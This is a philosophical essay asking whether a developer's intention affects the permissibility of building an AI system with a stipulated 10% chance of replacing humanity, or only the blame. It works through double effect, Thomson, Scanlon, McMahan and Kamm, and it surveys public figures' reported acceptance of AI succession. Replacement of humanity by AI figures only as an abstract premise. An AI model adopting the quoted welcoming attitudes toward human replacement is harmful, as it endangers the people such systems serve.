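# Whether a developer's intention affects the permissibility of risky AI development or only the blame

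## Two developers who build the same system

Some moral philosophers think the intention behind an act can affect whether the act is permissible. Others think it affects only what the act shows about the person, and so how much blame he deserves, while the rightness or wrongness of the act depends on other facts. Most of the examples come from medicine and war, such as a doctor whose painkiller will also kill the patient or a pilot whose target stands next to a hospital. The same question arises for developers of advanced AI systems. A few people in and around the industry have said publicly that they would accept, or even welcome, a world in which AI systems had replaced humanity, while others build the systems even though they describe that outcome as a catastrophe.

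### The matched pair

Two developers build the same AI system, with the same safeguards and on the same evidence. Both correctly estimate a 10% chance that it will replace humanity, meaning that AI systems will take humanity's place through the death or permanent disempowerment of people who have not agreed to it. One developer, the successionist, builds the system to bring this about. The other, the reluctant risk-taker, builds it for the medicines and wealth it may produce. She knows it may replace humanity and hopes it will not.

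The 10% figure is a stipulation, not an estimate for any real project. It already accounts for everything either developer will do later, including how each would respond to a warning. This is artificial, because someone who wants an outcome will normally do more to bring it about than someone who fears it, and two real developers with these aims would probably not run the same risk for long. But without the stipulation, a reader could mistake a difference in danger for a difference in intention. The benefits are also the same. There is a 90% chance that the successionist fails and his system cures the same diseases as hers. If replacement took the form of everyone's death, then with roughly eight billion people alive, each act would carry an expected toll of 800 million deaths, whether or not the developer wanted them.

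### Wrong acts and bad people

Almost anyone would think worse of the successionist, but it is less obvious whether they would be judging his act or what it shows about him, and the two judgments can differ. In *Self-Defense*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) separated them by distinguishing an excuse from a permission. Someone with an excuse has acted wrongly but is less at fault than he would otherwise have been, or not at fault at all, while someone with a permission has done nothing wrong.

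In Thomson's example of a permissible killing, a man who has long hated you drives a truck at you across a meadow, turning when you turn, and you can stop him only by blowing up the truck with him in it. You may do this, so you need no excuse. Suppose instead that a runaway trolley is heading toward you and you can deflect it only onto a bystander. Thomson thinks you plainly may not, though we might more or less excuse you if you did it out of fear. A developer could be in a similar position if a contractor forged the safety tests, she checked them with reasonable care, and the system she released killed people. In Thomson's terms, she would have done something she ought not to have done, but she would have a complete excuse.

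Fault can also occur without wrongdoing. Thomson imagines Alfred, who wants his dying wife dead and buys what he takes to be poison, but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may surely give it to her, since she needs it to live, but that he will be gravely at fault when he does. Alfred is mistaken about what he is holding, whereas neither developer is mistaken about anything, so his case does not apply directly to theirs. Still, if Thomson is right about Alfred, an act can be permissible even when its aim is thoroughly bad, so the successionist's bad purpose is not enough to establish that his act is wrong.

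Blame here means the response that is fitting to an agent because of the attitudes and reasoning his action showed. The Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes it from permissibility in much this way. In Wołk's summary, Scanlon holds that permissibility concerns what a person can justify to others, while blame concerns when moral criticism is warranted. Two people can therefore do equally wrong things and deserve different amounts of blame. Thomson goes further and thinks that intentions never affect permissibility.

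### Double effect

The best-known theory on which the aim does bear on permissibility is the doctrine of double effect. It depends on a distinction between what an agent intends and what she merely foresees. She intends an effect if she acts in order to produce it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else. She merely foresees it if she expects it but does not act for its sake. In Thomson's rough statement of the doctrine, a person may do what will cause a bad outcome in order to cause a good one if and only if two conditions hold:

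1. the good is in appropriate proportion to the bad;
2. the person does not intend the bad outcome as a means to the good one.

Her wording covers only harm used as a means, and the successionist wants replacement as his end. Older versions of the doctrine apply to him more directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* includes a 1949 formula by the theologian Joseph Mangan, who required that the agent intend the good effect and not the evil one, which rules out evil ends as well as evil means. He also required that the act be good or indifferent in itself, that the evil effect not produce the good one, and that the agent have "a proportionately grave reason" for allowing the evil. The idea goes back to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he intends to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs.

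On this view, the successionist fails whatever benefits his system brings, because he acts for the sake of the harm. The reluctant risk-taker meets the condition about intention, because she hopes that replacement will not happen. But she must also meet the condition of proportionality, which requires that the good she can expect from the system be great enough to justify the expected harm. The encyclopedia's example is a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. Even if he intends only to relieve the pain, the killing is unjustified. Plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to try to reduce the harm. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. For a developer, that might mean months of further testing while a competitor takes the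 market.

Some defenders of the ban on intended harm do not treat it as absolute. They hold that a justification strong enough to permit harm as a side effect may be too weak to permit the same harm as a means. On this view, the successionist would need a stronger justification than the reluctant risk-taker for running the same 10% risk, and deciding whether he had one would require an argument about particular benefits.

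According to McMahan (2009), defenders of the doctrine of double effect hold that a wrongful intention can make an act impermissible even if the same physical movements, with the same consequences, would be permissible when done with an acceptable intention. The two developers fit this description closely. McMahan calls the view, when someone accepts it for a wide range of acts, the relevance of intention to permissibility. As an editor of *Ethics* between 2000 and 2007, he reviewed submissions by junior philosophers who dismissed double effect in a footnote as something no reasonable person could take seriously. He took this as a sign that philosophical orthodoxy had shifted decisively. A shift in orthodoxy isn't an argument, but someone who calls the successionist's act more wrong because of his aim now has to defend a claim that earlier writers could often assume.

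Scanlon distinguishes two senses of "intention" in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's 2000 symposium, *Intention and Permissibility*. In the wide sense, a person does something intentionally if she is aware of doing it or realises that it will be a consequence of what she does. In the narrow sense, her intention is her reason for acting, which includes only those things she knew she was doing that she counted in favour of acting.

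Both developers endanger humanity intentionally in the wide sense, since both knew of the danger and went ahead. Only the successionist intends humanity's replacement in the narrow sense, which is the sense that matters for double effect. Scanlon points out that intention in the wide sense also shows something about how a person weighed her reasons. If she knew of a consequence and went ahead, then, unless she was being irrational, she did not regard it as a conclusive reason to stop. The reluctant risk-taker judged in this way that a one-in-ten chance of humanity's replacement was not conclusive. Critics may hold that against her, but she did not count the chance in the system's favour, as the successionist did.

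Reluctance itself plays no part in the doctrine of double effect. A third developer might build the system for money and not mind if it replaced everyone. He doesn't aim at replacement, so on the question of intention the doctrine groups him with the reluctant risk-taker. Several of the real people whom journalists call successionists sound more like him than like the successionist in the matched pair.

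### What people have said

Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, is the usual first example. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes Page arguing with Elon Musk at a party in Napa Valley in July 2015. By Tegmark's account, Page held that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution, and that if people let digital minds be free instead of stopping or enslaving them, the outcome is almost certain to be good. He worried mainly that paranoia about AI would delay this, or that the military would take AI over. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. Page predicted a good outcome, and Tegmark doesn't attribute to him any wish for humanity to end. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) paraphrases Page more strongly, as thinking that we should let digital minds "take over". Tegmark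 was there, so his version deserves more weight, though it relies on one person's memory.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, has talked about extinction more directly. In a 2023 talk he said that "we should not resist succession". For a Wall Street Journal essay, excerpted at length in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, David A. Price later asked him whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton replied that he saw nothing sacred in human DNA, and that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, "I think it would be OK". He expressed acceptance under a large condition, but Landymore's report of the same interview, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, has a title that credits such people with a hope he did not express. Landymore also usefully cautions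 that Sutton does not make the decisions at the big technology firms or design their models.

Daniel Faggella comes nearest to stating replacement as a goal. He argues that AI development should aim to create a "worthy successor" to humankind, which Vox explains as an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to replace us. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though attendance did not imply agreement. Vox found that some guests hoped to merge with machines, while others expected humanity to give way altogether. One guest, a researcher at a major AI company whom Vox does not name, said he was "okay with" no humans surviving, because human writing had trained the AIs and the human spirit would in some sense live on. He may well help to build such systems, but he did not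 say that his purpose was to end humanity. Faggella does state a purpose, but Vox describes him as a market researcher, not as someone who builds frontier models.

Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the effective accelerationism movement, runs a company that aims to build highly efficient computers. He has written that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Someone with no allegiance to human bodies could want people to survive, want them gone, or not care. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told Price that few people believe humans should get out of the way for AI, but that those few hold very influential positions. Lanier is well placed to observe this, but it is only his impression, and nobody has counted how many people hold the view.

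Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label "successionist" excuses too many people. Torres argues that many in Silicon Valley who reject successionism still want "posthumans" to usurp the biological species, provided that these posthumans are transformed versions of human beings. The definition of replacement used here depends on consent, so it covers a person who dies or loses all power because others chose it, but not one who chooses to upload her mind.

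Other developers name the danger and carry on. Sam Altman wrote in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* collects later remarks in which he described the bad case as "lights out for all of us" and the good case as almost too good to talk about. The article's headline matter presents him as regarding human extinction as a best-case scenario. That inference relies on a 2017 blog post in which Altman guessed that people would either serve as a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or find a way to merge with it. It is fair to ask whether a merged humanity would still be humanity, but Altman preferred merging to fading away, and he has not said that he wants people to die out.

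*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an anonymous builder at one of the big AI labs who is even closer to the reluctant risk-taker. He told Ruxandra Teslo that the permanent disempowerment of humanity was "not my preferred outcome", that he could see no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and that he most feared everyone's death. But he thinks superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, so he may also think that his own work adds little to the danger. The reluctant risk-taker can't say this, because she knows that her system carries a 10% chance of replacement.

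None of these people has said that he is building a particular system so that it will replace humanity. The successionist in the matched pair is a composite. A few people have come close to stating his aim, but other people do most of the kind of work he does.

### The exact question

Suppose that the benefits of the system are great enough to justify a 10% chance of replacement. Then the reluctant risk-taker is permitted to build it. If intention affects permissibility, the successionist is not, even though he would write the same code and expose the same people to the same danger. If it doesn't, he is permitted to build it too, though he is a worse person than she is. Many readers will think it more likely that no benefit could justify such a risk to people who have not agreed to it. In that case both developers act wrongly, but the question remains whether his aim makes his act more wrong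 than hers or only makes him more to blame.

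## The bomber pilot who asks what he may do

### Two raids

Thomson argues against double effect with a pair of wartime cases that its defenders often use. In Strategic Bomber, the Bads have invaded the country of Good, and a Good pilot has orders to bomb a munitions factory. His bombs will also kill the children in a nearby hospital. In Terror Bomber, the pilot has orders to bomb a children's hospital to terrify the Bads into suing for peace. Most people think the first pilot may drop his bombs but the second may not. Defenders of double effect say this is because the first merely foresees the children's deaths, while the second intends them as a means of winning the war.

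In Thomson's version, the pilots have different targets, so they differ in more than intention. In McMahan's (2009) *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, both pilots are fighting a just war, and both bomb the same military facility and destroy the hospital next to it. The tactical bomber wants to destroy the facility, while the terror bomber attacks it only because that is the best way to cause an explosion large enough to demolish the hospital. In both cases, the same children die and the same side wins. McMahan's pilots, like the two developers, differ only in intention, although the terror bomber wants the deaths as a means and the successionist wants replacement as an end.

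### The adviser's answer

Thomson imagines a pilot whose superiors have ordered him to bomb a place that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. Before the raid, he asks us whether he may do it. If double effect is right, we have to tell him that it depends on what he would intend. He may drop the bombs if he would be trying to destroy the factory and merely foreseeing that the children will die, but not if he would be trying to kill the children to terrorize the Bads and merely foreseeing the loss of the factory.

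Thomson thinks it would be a "queer performance" for the pilot to decide whether he may drop the bombs by "looking inward" for his intention, and she doubts that anyone can really think he should. He seems to need facts that don't change when he examines his motives: how much the factory matters to the war, how many children are in the hospital, and whether he could destroy one without the other.

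Thomson concludes that we should accept the Irrelevance-of-Intention-to-Permissibility Thesis, which says that the intention with which a person would do something has no bearing on whether he may do it. She thinks a person's intention matters morally only because he may be at fault for acting on it, and being at fault doesn't make an act impermissible, as Alfred's case was meant to show. On her view, double effect therefore fails as an account of what people may do, though someone could keep it as an account of when people are at fault. McMahan adds that even philosophers who accept her thesis allow for special cases, such as someone who has promised to act only with a certain intention.

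The derivation won't persuade defenders of double effect, because they will deny from the start that intention matters only through fault. Much therefore depends on how absurd the adviser's answer seems, but Thomson concedes, about similar advice to Alfred, that a remark can be odd and still be true.

If intention doesn't separate the two raids, either something else does or they are not so different. Thomson compares Strategic Bomber with a case where a runaway trolley is heading toward you and you can save yourself only by blowing it up, which will also kill a bystander beside the track. She thinks you may not do this, even though the bystander's death would be a side effect. She suggests that if the pilot may still bomb the factory, it is because he is fighting a war and more is at stake. She is also attracted to the view that terror bombing is wrong because it is almost never necessary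 for any acceptable purpose. McMahan objects that terror bombing would then be permissible whenever it worked a little better than bombing military targets, and few people who condemn it think their objection depends on how well it works.

Scanlon gives a version of the pilot's question in his half of Scanlon and Dancy, in which you are the Prime Minister. A commander describes a raid that would destroy a munitions plant and kill a certain number of civilians, whose deaths would probably weaken public support for the war. He asks whether the raid is morally permissible. You would not reply that this depends on whether he would be trying to kill the civilians or would merely regard their deaths as a useful side effect. The deaths help the commander either way, so the question about intention could only be about his reasons.

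Scanlon also has an explanation of why the reply sounds wrong. People use moral principles to decide what to do and, afterwards, to criticise how someone decided. Suppose someone breaks a promise to make money. Afterwards you can truly say that he was wrong to treat the money as a good enough reason. But if he had asked you in advance why he should keep the promise, you would have told him that he had made it, not that he would be breaking it for money. Scanlon thinks defenders of double effect mistake a correct criticism of the terror bomber's reasoning for the explanation of why his raid is wrong. In Scanlon's view, the raid is wrong because it lacks the kind of benefit that could justify it. He does not claim to have shown that intention never matters, and he thinks it unclear whether any general argument could show that.

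### The same question from a board

Suppose the directors of an AI company ask an outside adviser whether they may start a training run. The resulting system has a 10% chance of replacing humanity and will otherwise cure many diseases. The adviser says they may start if they want the cures, but not if they want humanity replaced.

Anyone living under that risk could fairly complain that she had advised on the wrong question. She has not said whether the safety tests are good enough, whether cures could justify such a danger, or whether it matters that nobody outside the company agreed to it. Whether the run is justified seems to depend on the answers, and the directors can't make an unjustified run permissible by wanting the cures more sincerely.

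Members of a board can also have different intentions. Suppose five directors vote for the run because of the cures and two because they hope for replacement. If the two resign the next morning, the company still starts the same run at the same risk, and it would be strange if their leaving made the run permissible. A defender of double effect can reply that each director answers for his own vote, so the two voted wrongly and the five did not. That is coherent, but then facts other than the directors' intentions settle whether the run may start, which is what the board asked.

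An adviser to a real company would want to know about the two directors, because people who hope for replacement may ignore a warning. The matched pair leaves out such differences in behavior.

### Whether the answer is really absurd

McMahan points out that most people in recorded history have not found it odd to tell others that what they may do can depend on their intentions. Most have thought that a bad intention could make an otherwise permissible act wrong, though few have thought that a good intention could make an otherwise wrong act permissible.

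Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, gives several modern examples, although he thinks that intention is irrelevant to permissibility. When Churchill decided in early 1942 to raid populated areas of Germany to break civilian morale, many British officers objected that civilian deaths should only ever be a by-product of attacks on military targets. Seventy years later, Douglas, Kerridge and Ankeny interviewed eighteen palliative care specialists about sedating dying patients. Almost all thought it important to cultivate the intention of easing the patient's suffering and not of causing death, and they considered their intentions when judging whether they were acting permissibly. Markoč notes that these doctors had learned double effect in their training and might have to explain themselves to a committee, so some of them may have been giving the approved answer. The examples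 show only that people do consider their own intentions when judging what they may do, and they may be mistaken to do so.

McMahan doesn't think the pilot should examine his intentions to find out what he may do. A conscientious person usually has no settled intention to examine until she has judged whether the act is permissible, and her judgment then affects what she intends. A pilot who concludes that the factory is important enough to justify the raid will normally fly in order to destroy the factory.

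This works well for a board that is still deciding, but less well for the successionist, who wanted replacement before he had a system to build. Markoč doubts that it works even for ordinary people. He says he can judge an act permissible, even generous, and still know that he would be doing it for a selfish reason. Someone who decides to give half his salary to Oxfam to boast to his charity-minded friends still has that aim after he learns that the gift is admirable.

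McMahan has a different reply for someone whose aim is already fixed. The terror bomber knows why he wants to drop the bombs and can sensibly ask whether he may drop them for that reason. Thomson and her opponents can agree that terrorizing the enemy does not justify killing children. Defenders of double effect conclude that he would act impermissibly if he killed them for that purpose. The successionist could ask whether he may build the system in order to replace humanity, and defenders of double effect would say no.

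This shows that the question makes sense, but Thomson can accept that. Something other than the agent's reason may justify his act. If the cures are enough to justify the run, they can still justify it when the successionist carries it out, even though he doesn't care about them. Going from "this reason doesn't justify the act" to "you may not do the act for this reason" requires assuming that permissibility depends on the agent's reason, which Thomson denies.

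In a reply that Markoč discusses, the philosopher Ralph Wedgwood says the adviser should tell the pilot that he may drop the bombs, but not with the intention of killing the children. This sounds much more natural than the answer in Thomson's story, because the pilot can follow it by acting for a better reason. Markoč asks about a pilot who can't, because he has learned all his life that killing the enemy's children is a worthy goal and has no time to rethink it. Nobody else can fly the plane, so if he may not act on the only intention he has, the raid can't go ahead, however much depends on it. In the same way, if only successionists were able to run a justified training project, patients would have to go without the cures. A defender of double effect can accept these results, but they are a lot to accept just to keep a bad aim out of an act whose effects are otherwise acceptable.

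Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen explains the oddity without making intention irrelevant. As Markoč reports his view, the adviser treats the pilot's future intention as a settled fact that limits what he may do, when he could and should shape it to fit his beliefs about what is permissible. The same mistake is possible with facts that are plainly relevant. Suppose the board asks whether it may start the run, and the adviser answers that this depends on whether the directors are going to skip the safety tests. The answer is strange because skipping the tests is up to them, but nobody would conclude that safety tests don't matter. She should have said that they may start provided they do the tests. Perhaps she could also say that they may start provided they aren't doing it to get rid of us.

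Lippert-Rasmussen finds nothing odd about considering an agent's intention after the event, or about a third party privately working out what the agent ought to do given that intention. If the advice sounded odd because intention is irrelevant, these judgments should sound odd too. His explanation is good but incomplete. The comparison with safety tests is imperfect because a board can order tests immediately but can't order itself to stop wanting something.

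Advice that depends on motive doesn't always sound strange. In one of Markoč's examples, an adviser tells a manager that he may fire a woman because she is incompetent, but not because she refused to sleep with him. Markoč thinks this sounds natural because such a motive normally comes with other wrongs: it helps to exclude people from jobs, it insults them if they find out, and it suggests that the manager will do the same again. If none of these were present, and the woman really were incompetent and ought to lose her job, Markoč expects that the advice would sound as odd as the advice to the pilot. Many readers will still think that the manager has wronged her. Thomson would say that they are judging the manager and not the dismissal, but her general thesis looks less obvious here than in the pilot's case.

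### Moral resolutions

*We don't torture* (Holton 2017) defends looking inward on different grounds. Temptation corrupts judgment, so people who decide each case on its merits often talk themselves into an exception. Dieters who plan to freeze any leftovers immediately lose more weight than dieters who only aim to lose weight. But the advantage disappears if the plan includes their reason, that they want to stay slim, because thinking about the reason leads them to reconsider.

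Holton thinks that something similar happened to the Bush administration when it reopened the question of torture after 2001. Its legal advisers defined physical torture as requiring pain like that of organ failure or death. Holton suggests that the best advice for these officials may have been "We don't torture". That would have reminded them of an earlier resolution, and since a resolution is a kind of intention, they would have been considering their own intentions in order to decide well.

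A company could protect itself in the same way, by deciding how much risk it will run before it is under pressure and refusing to reopen the question when a competitor overtakes it. But Holton admits that this does not restore the doctrine of double effect. A resolution helps people avoid doing wrong or remember what is wrong, but it doesn't make anything wrong that wasn't already. He also agrees with Thomson and Scanlon that a pilot who wants the civilians dead can't make his raid permissible by deciding to intend the factory's destruction instead.

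Holton brings intention back in by considering what people resolve not to do. They resolve not to murder, steal or torture, and each of these words implies an intention. A person can kill someone unintentionally, but it would be odd to say that he murdered someone unintentionally. Holton thinks that resolutions need such terms to be effective, and that our moral judgments rest on intentional actions like these. In central cases, he says, one can't change the intention without changing the action. If he is right, it is a mistake to say the two developers are doing the same thing for different reasons.

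But a resolution of the kind Holton recommends would not protect anyone from the reluctant risk-taker. Money, cures and competitors tempt her to accept a 10% risk, not to aim at replacement, so she could run that risk every year and still keep a resolution never to aim at replacement. She needs a resolution about how much danger to impose on people, whatever her purpose. The word "murder" doesn't clearly separate her from the successionist either. Holton notes that people dispute whether murder requires trying to kill or only recklessness about killing, and a person who knowingly takes a one-in-ten chance with everyone's life may well count as reckless.

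### What the victims can complain about

The replies so far concern the person who is deciding, but another approach starts with the people he endangers. Warren Quinn, as McMahan reports his view, holds that a person's right against harm is stronger when the harm is intended than when it is merely foreseen. If Quinn is right, the successionist infringes a stronger right than the reluctant risk-taker does, although both expose the same people to the same danger. The successionist's aim would then make his act worse because of his victims' rights, and not only because it reflects badly on him.

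Frances Kamm denies that people have such a right. She considers the children whom a terror bomber will kill, and supposes that a tactical bomber could permissibly drop the same bombs. She says the children can cite nothing that affects them as a reason for the terror bomber not to drop the bombs. They have no right that he refrain merely to keep his bad intention from leading to the bombing. On Kamm's view, a person exposed to the developers' 10% risk could object to the risk, but would have no additional objection to the successionist's hopes.

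McMahan answers with a case he calls Altruistic Killer. An enemy is about to murder an innocent man. You can save him only by shooting the enemy first, but your gun's recoil will break several of your bones. That injury is serious enough to make it permissible not to save him. You are unusually altruistic and would normally accept the injury, but you also know that if this man dies, surgeons can use his organs to save several other people. So you decide to let the enemy kill him. If intention is irrelevant to permissibility, this must still be permissible, although most people will feel that it isn't.

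Then you realise that the enemy might damage the organs. To protect them, you shoot the innocent man in the head yourself, breaking your bones as you do so. He dies at the same time as he would have died anyway. By Kamm's standard he has no complaint, because nothing that affects him makes your killing him worse than your leaving him to the enemy. Yet it seems clear that you may not kill him, and that he has a right that you not kill him, even though he has no right that you save him.

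Kamm and Thomson both accept that killing is often worse than letting die. McMahan argues that Kamm's objection, if it worked, would also count against that distinction. He says that whether you kill the man or let the enemy kill him is a fact about you that makes no difference to what the man suffers. If a right can depend on that fact, it might also depend on whether you intend a death or merely foresee it, as Quinn thinks.

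McMahan considers two objections. The first is that the comparison is unfair, because you would break several bones saving the man but lose nothing by not killing him. McMahan replies that people still think killing is wrong when refraining from it requires a great sacrifice, and that in his story you break your bones by killing the man. The second objection comes from Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who meets a soldier about to execute twenty villagers. The soldier will free nineteen of them if the traveller kills one. Most people think he may, because that villager would have died anyway. McMahan doesn't settle when such a killing is permissible, but he thinks Altruistic Killer is different, because you could save the man and instead use his death to benefit others. Someone who rejects the relevance of intention can't say that this is also why it would be wrong to let him die for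 his organs, so they have to use the difference between killing and letting die to explain why shooting him is wrong.

The case seriously weakens Kamm's objection, but it weakens Thomson's less. Anybody watching could tell the difference between shooting someone and leaving him for someone else to shoot, so an adviser can tell you not to shoot him without asking you to examine your own mind. McMahan's two pilots, however, differ only in their states of mind. Thomson can therefore treat the distinction between killing and letting die as a fact about the world and still reject a distinction between intentions. McMahan says that the two distinctions are separate, and claims only that a right against intended killing *can* be stronger in the way Quinn suggests.

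Altruistic Killer also bears on some developers' excuse that superintelligence is coming whatever anyone does, which the anonymous builder who spoke to Teslo believed. If a person keeps his right not to be killed by you even when somebody else is about to kill him, then people keep their rights against a developer even when a competitor would endanger them just as much. This applies whether or not the developer hopes they will survive.

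### Cases that differ only in intention

Uwe Steinhoff objects to how defenders of double effect collect their intuitions. He thinks the usual examples of tactical and terror bombing differ in ways unrelated to intention, and that these differences produce our contrasting judgments. When only the intention differs, he sees no difference in what is permissible. Moschella (2023) sets out this challenge and tries to answer it in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*.

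Steinhoff discusses a pair of arson cases that Alexander Sarch devised. Alan takes money to burn down a building, knowing that a person inside will die. Bobby takes money to kill that person by burning down the building. Both regret the death but care more about the money. In a pair of Steinhoff's own, someone pursuing a just cause throws a grenade at a mark in front of a pedestrian. In one version the thrower intends the pedestrian's death, and in the other the thrower merely foresees it.

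Moschella agrees that Alan and Bobby are equally culpable, but says that double effect doesn't imply otherwise. It has never permitted people to cause whatever harm they like as a side effect, and Alan's fee comes nowhere near justifying a death. She does see a difference between the two versions of the pedestrian case, but thinks they make a poor test because we don't know what the just cause is or why the thrower couldn't wait for the pedestrian to move. Readers may assume that the throw is unjustified in both versions, and so conclude that intention makes no difference to whether it is permissible.

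Moschella proposes a better pair of cases. A runaway trolley is heading toward five people, and you can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one person, a local politician whose policies you think are harmful. In the first version, you turn the trolley to save the five and merely foresee the politician's death. In the second, you also intend her death, as a way to end her policies. Moschella thinks the first act is right and the second wrong. She asks anyone who disagrees to imagine explaining themselves to the politician's widower. In the first version, but not the second, you could honestly tell him that you acted only to save the five.

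This meets Steinhoff's demand, because the trolley and the people are the same in both versions and turning it has a good justification. But the widower's reaction doesn't settle the matter. His horror at learning that you had wanted his wife dead would be appropriate whether your intention made the act wrong or only made you much more to blame. Moschella's verdict also implies that if you know you could not turn the trolley without also aiming at the politician's death, you must let the five die. The five could reasonably protest that their lives should not depend on your political views.

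Moschella bases her defense of double effect on a natural law theory rather than on intuitions. On this theory, it is always wrong to intend damage to a basic human good such as life. She argues that when a person chooses something, even as a means, he sets his will on it and shapes himself around it, which he does not do when he accepts a side effect. She also treats proportionality as mainly a question of fairness, not of adding up benefits. The reluctant risk-taker would therefore have to show that she is not unfairly putting her own good, or that of the people she helps, ahead of the good of those she endangers. Readers who don't already hold the theory will want to know why the way an agent shapes himself should determine what he may do to other people, which the trolley case doesn't explain.

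The matched pair also meets Steinhoff's demand, but it can fail in the same way as the arson case. A reader who finds both developers' acts impermissible may think intention cannot change either verdict. To test whether intention matters, he could replace the 10% with a risk he would accept.

### What is left of the argument

Markoč, who shares Thomson's conclusion, has examined why the adviser's answer sounds odd more closely than anyone else discussed here. He thinks it sounds odd because the pilot's intention seems to matter so little beside the children and the war. He rejects the explanation that people never consider their intentions, since they often do. He also rejects the explanation that considering them is impossible or confused, since people can reflect on what they intend and sometimes change it.

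If so, the oddity is not independent evidence for Thomson's thesis. People find the answer odd because they already feel that intention is unimportant, and a defender of double effect who doesn't share that feeling still has no reason to adopt it. Markoč therefore abandons the argument but keeps the thesis. He thinks the best case for the irrelevance of intention is that every attempt to show why a bad intention should make an act impermissible has failed.

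The intuition still has some weight. It is strong when an adviser can see that the stakes are high and that the agent's aim won't change them. It may be weaker when the reasons for and against the act are closely balanced, and Markoč mentions the suggestion that a bad intention could then make the act impermissible. This might apply to a training run that puts everyone at risk in order to find cures, if the cures would only just justify the risk.

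So the pilot's question gives the board good reason to look first at the system and the people it would endanger. It gives much weaker support to Thomson's claim that the directors' aims can never matter in themselves. Markoč's negative case supports that claim better, but only as long as nobody can explain how a developer's aim wrongs the people he endangers.

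## A raid that destroys a factory and spreads terror: which benefits can justify killing

Someone who denies that the terror bomber's intention makes his raid wrong must still explain why it is wrong. Scanlon thinks that only some benefits can justify an exception to principles against killing people or in favour of rescuing them, and that what other people gain from a person's death usually can't. If he is right, humanity's replacement might be a benefit that neither developer may use as a justification.

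### Three hospital cases

In his half of Scanlon and Dancy, Scanlon develops this answer from three hospital cases. In Drug Shortage, five patients in Room B and one in Room A will soon die of the same disease. The hospital's medicine could cure all five, but the patient in Room A is so ill that he would need the whole supply. Everyone agrees that the staff may give it to the five. In Transplant, the five need organs, and the man in Room A is only there for a check-up. A doctor could give him a lethal injection instead of the inoculation he expects and use his organs to save the five. Everyone agrees that she may not, and the reason might simply be that she would be killing him rather than letting him die.

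Drug/Transplant combines the two. The man in Room A has the disease and needs the medicine. The five in Room B need organs and can have his if he dies of his illness. Everyone Scanlon has asked says that the staff may not withhold the medicine. Yet they would be treating him just as they treated the patient in Drug Shortage, which nobody called killing, and they would save just as many people. Double effect easily explains the difference: in Drug Shortage the staff only foresee that a patient will die, whereas in Drug/Transplant they withhold the medicine so that he will die in time for the transplants. Scanlon grants that this explanation is, on its face, extremely plausible.

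Our reactions might depend on the special duties hospitals owe their patients, so Scanlon also gives a version set on the road. You hear on the radio that a car taking medicine to a dying man has stalled, and you could easily restart it. You also know that if he dies very soon, five people will get the transplants they need. It still seems that you have to help him.

Scanlon's own explanation relies on contractualism, his theory that an act is wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. We find the exceptions to a principle by asking what the people it affects could object to. For example, promises would be useless if people could break them whenever they liked, but having to keep every promise no matter what would be too heavy a burden. The exceptions we recognise lie between these extremes, and finding them takes judgment.

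Under the rescue principle, roughly, you should save someone from death if you easily can. An exception for cases where the death would help other people is justified only if those people could reasonably object to a principle without it, as they sometimes can. If killing you is the only way to stop your body from killing someone, he can hardly be denied a claim to be free of that threat, and recognising his claim does little to diminish your status as a person. People who need your organs are asking for much more, because if their need justified an exception, everyone would start with an equal claim on everyone else's body. Scanlon thinks nobody could reasonably reject the idea that each person has special authority over his own life and body.

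The five patients' need for organs therefore creates no exception to the duty to treat the man in Room A. In Drug Shortage, the five need medicine, which doesn't belong to the sixth patient in the way his heart does. The doctor's reasons don't affect whether her act is permissible in either case. She would still act wrongly in Drug/Transplant if she withheld the medicine because she couldn't be bothered to fetch it, and she would still act permissibly in Drug Shortage if she gave it to the five and was delighted that the sixth patient would die.

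Scanlon admits that he has no full defence of the idea about bodies. He also accepts that a defensible rule may have to be weaker and more complex than one that forbids counting any advantage from a victim's death.

### Counting the factory but not the panic

In *Moral Dimensions*, Scanlon (2008) assumes that an army at war may use normally forbidden deadly force only if it can expect some military advantage, such as destroying enemy combatants or war materials. Under this rule, the army must also keep the expected harm to noncombatants as small as it can while still gaining that advantage, and the harm must be proportional to the advantage's importance. Scanlon adds that noncombatant deaths don't count as a military advantage just because they would shorten the war by lowering public morale. The terror bomber offers no other justification, so his raid is impermissible.

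A raid on a munitions factory might also frighten the public into wanting peace. In Scanlon's view, a raid with both effects is permissible only if destroying the factory is enough to justify it. Suppose that destroying the factory is important enough to justify 100 civilian deaths, but no more. If the raid would kill 60 people, the air force may carry it out, even if the pilot hopes to cause panic. If it would kill 300, the air force may not, even if the panic would end the war early and save a thousand lives, because the benefits of panic can't help justify the deaths.

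The commander must also look for a less deadly way to destroy the factory, perhaps by attacking when the streets nearby are empty. This requirement applies even if he wants to cause panic and such an attack would cause less of it.

### The two developers at 10% and at 0.1%

In the matched pair, the medicines and wealth correspond to destroying the factory, and any good replacement might do corresponds to the panic. To decide whether either developer may build the system, we ask whether the medicines and wealth justify the risk, leaving out the supposed value of replacement. The deaths and the loss of power still count as harms. Because the two systems are the same, the answer is the same for both developers.

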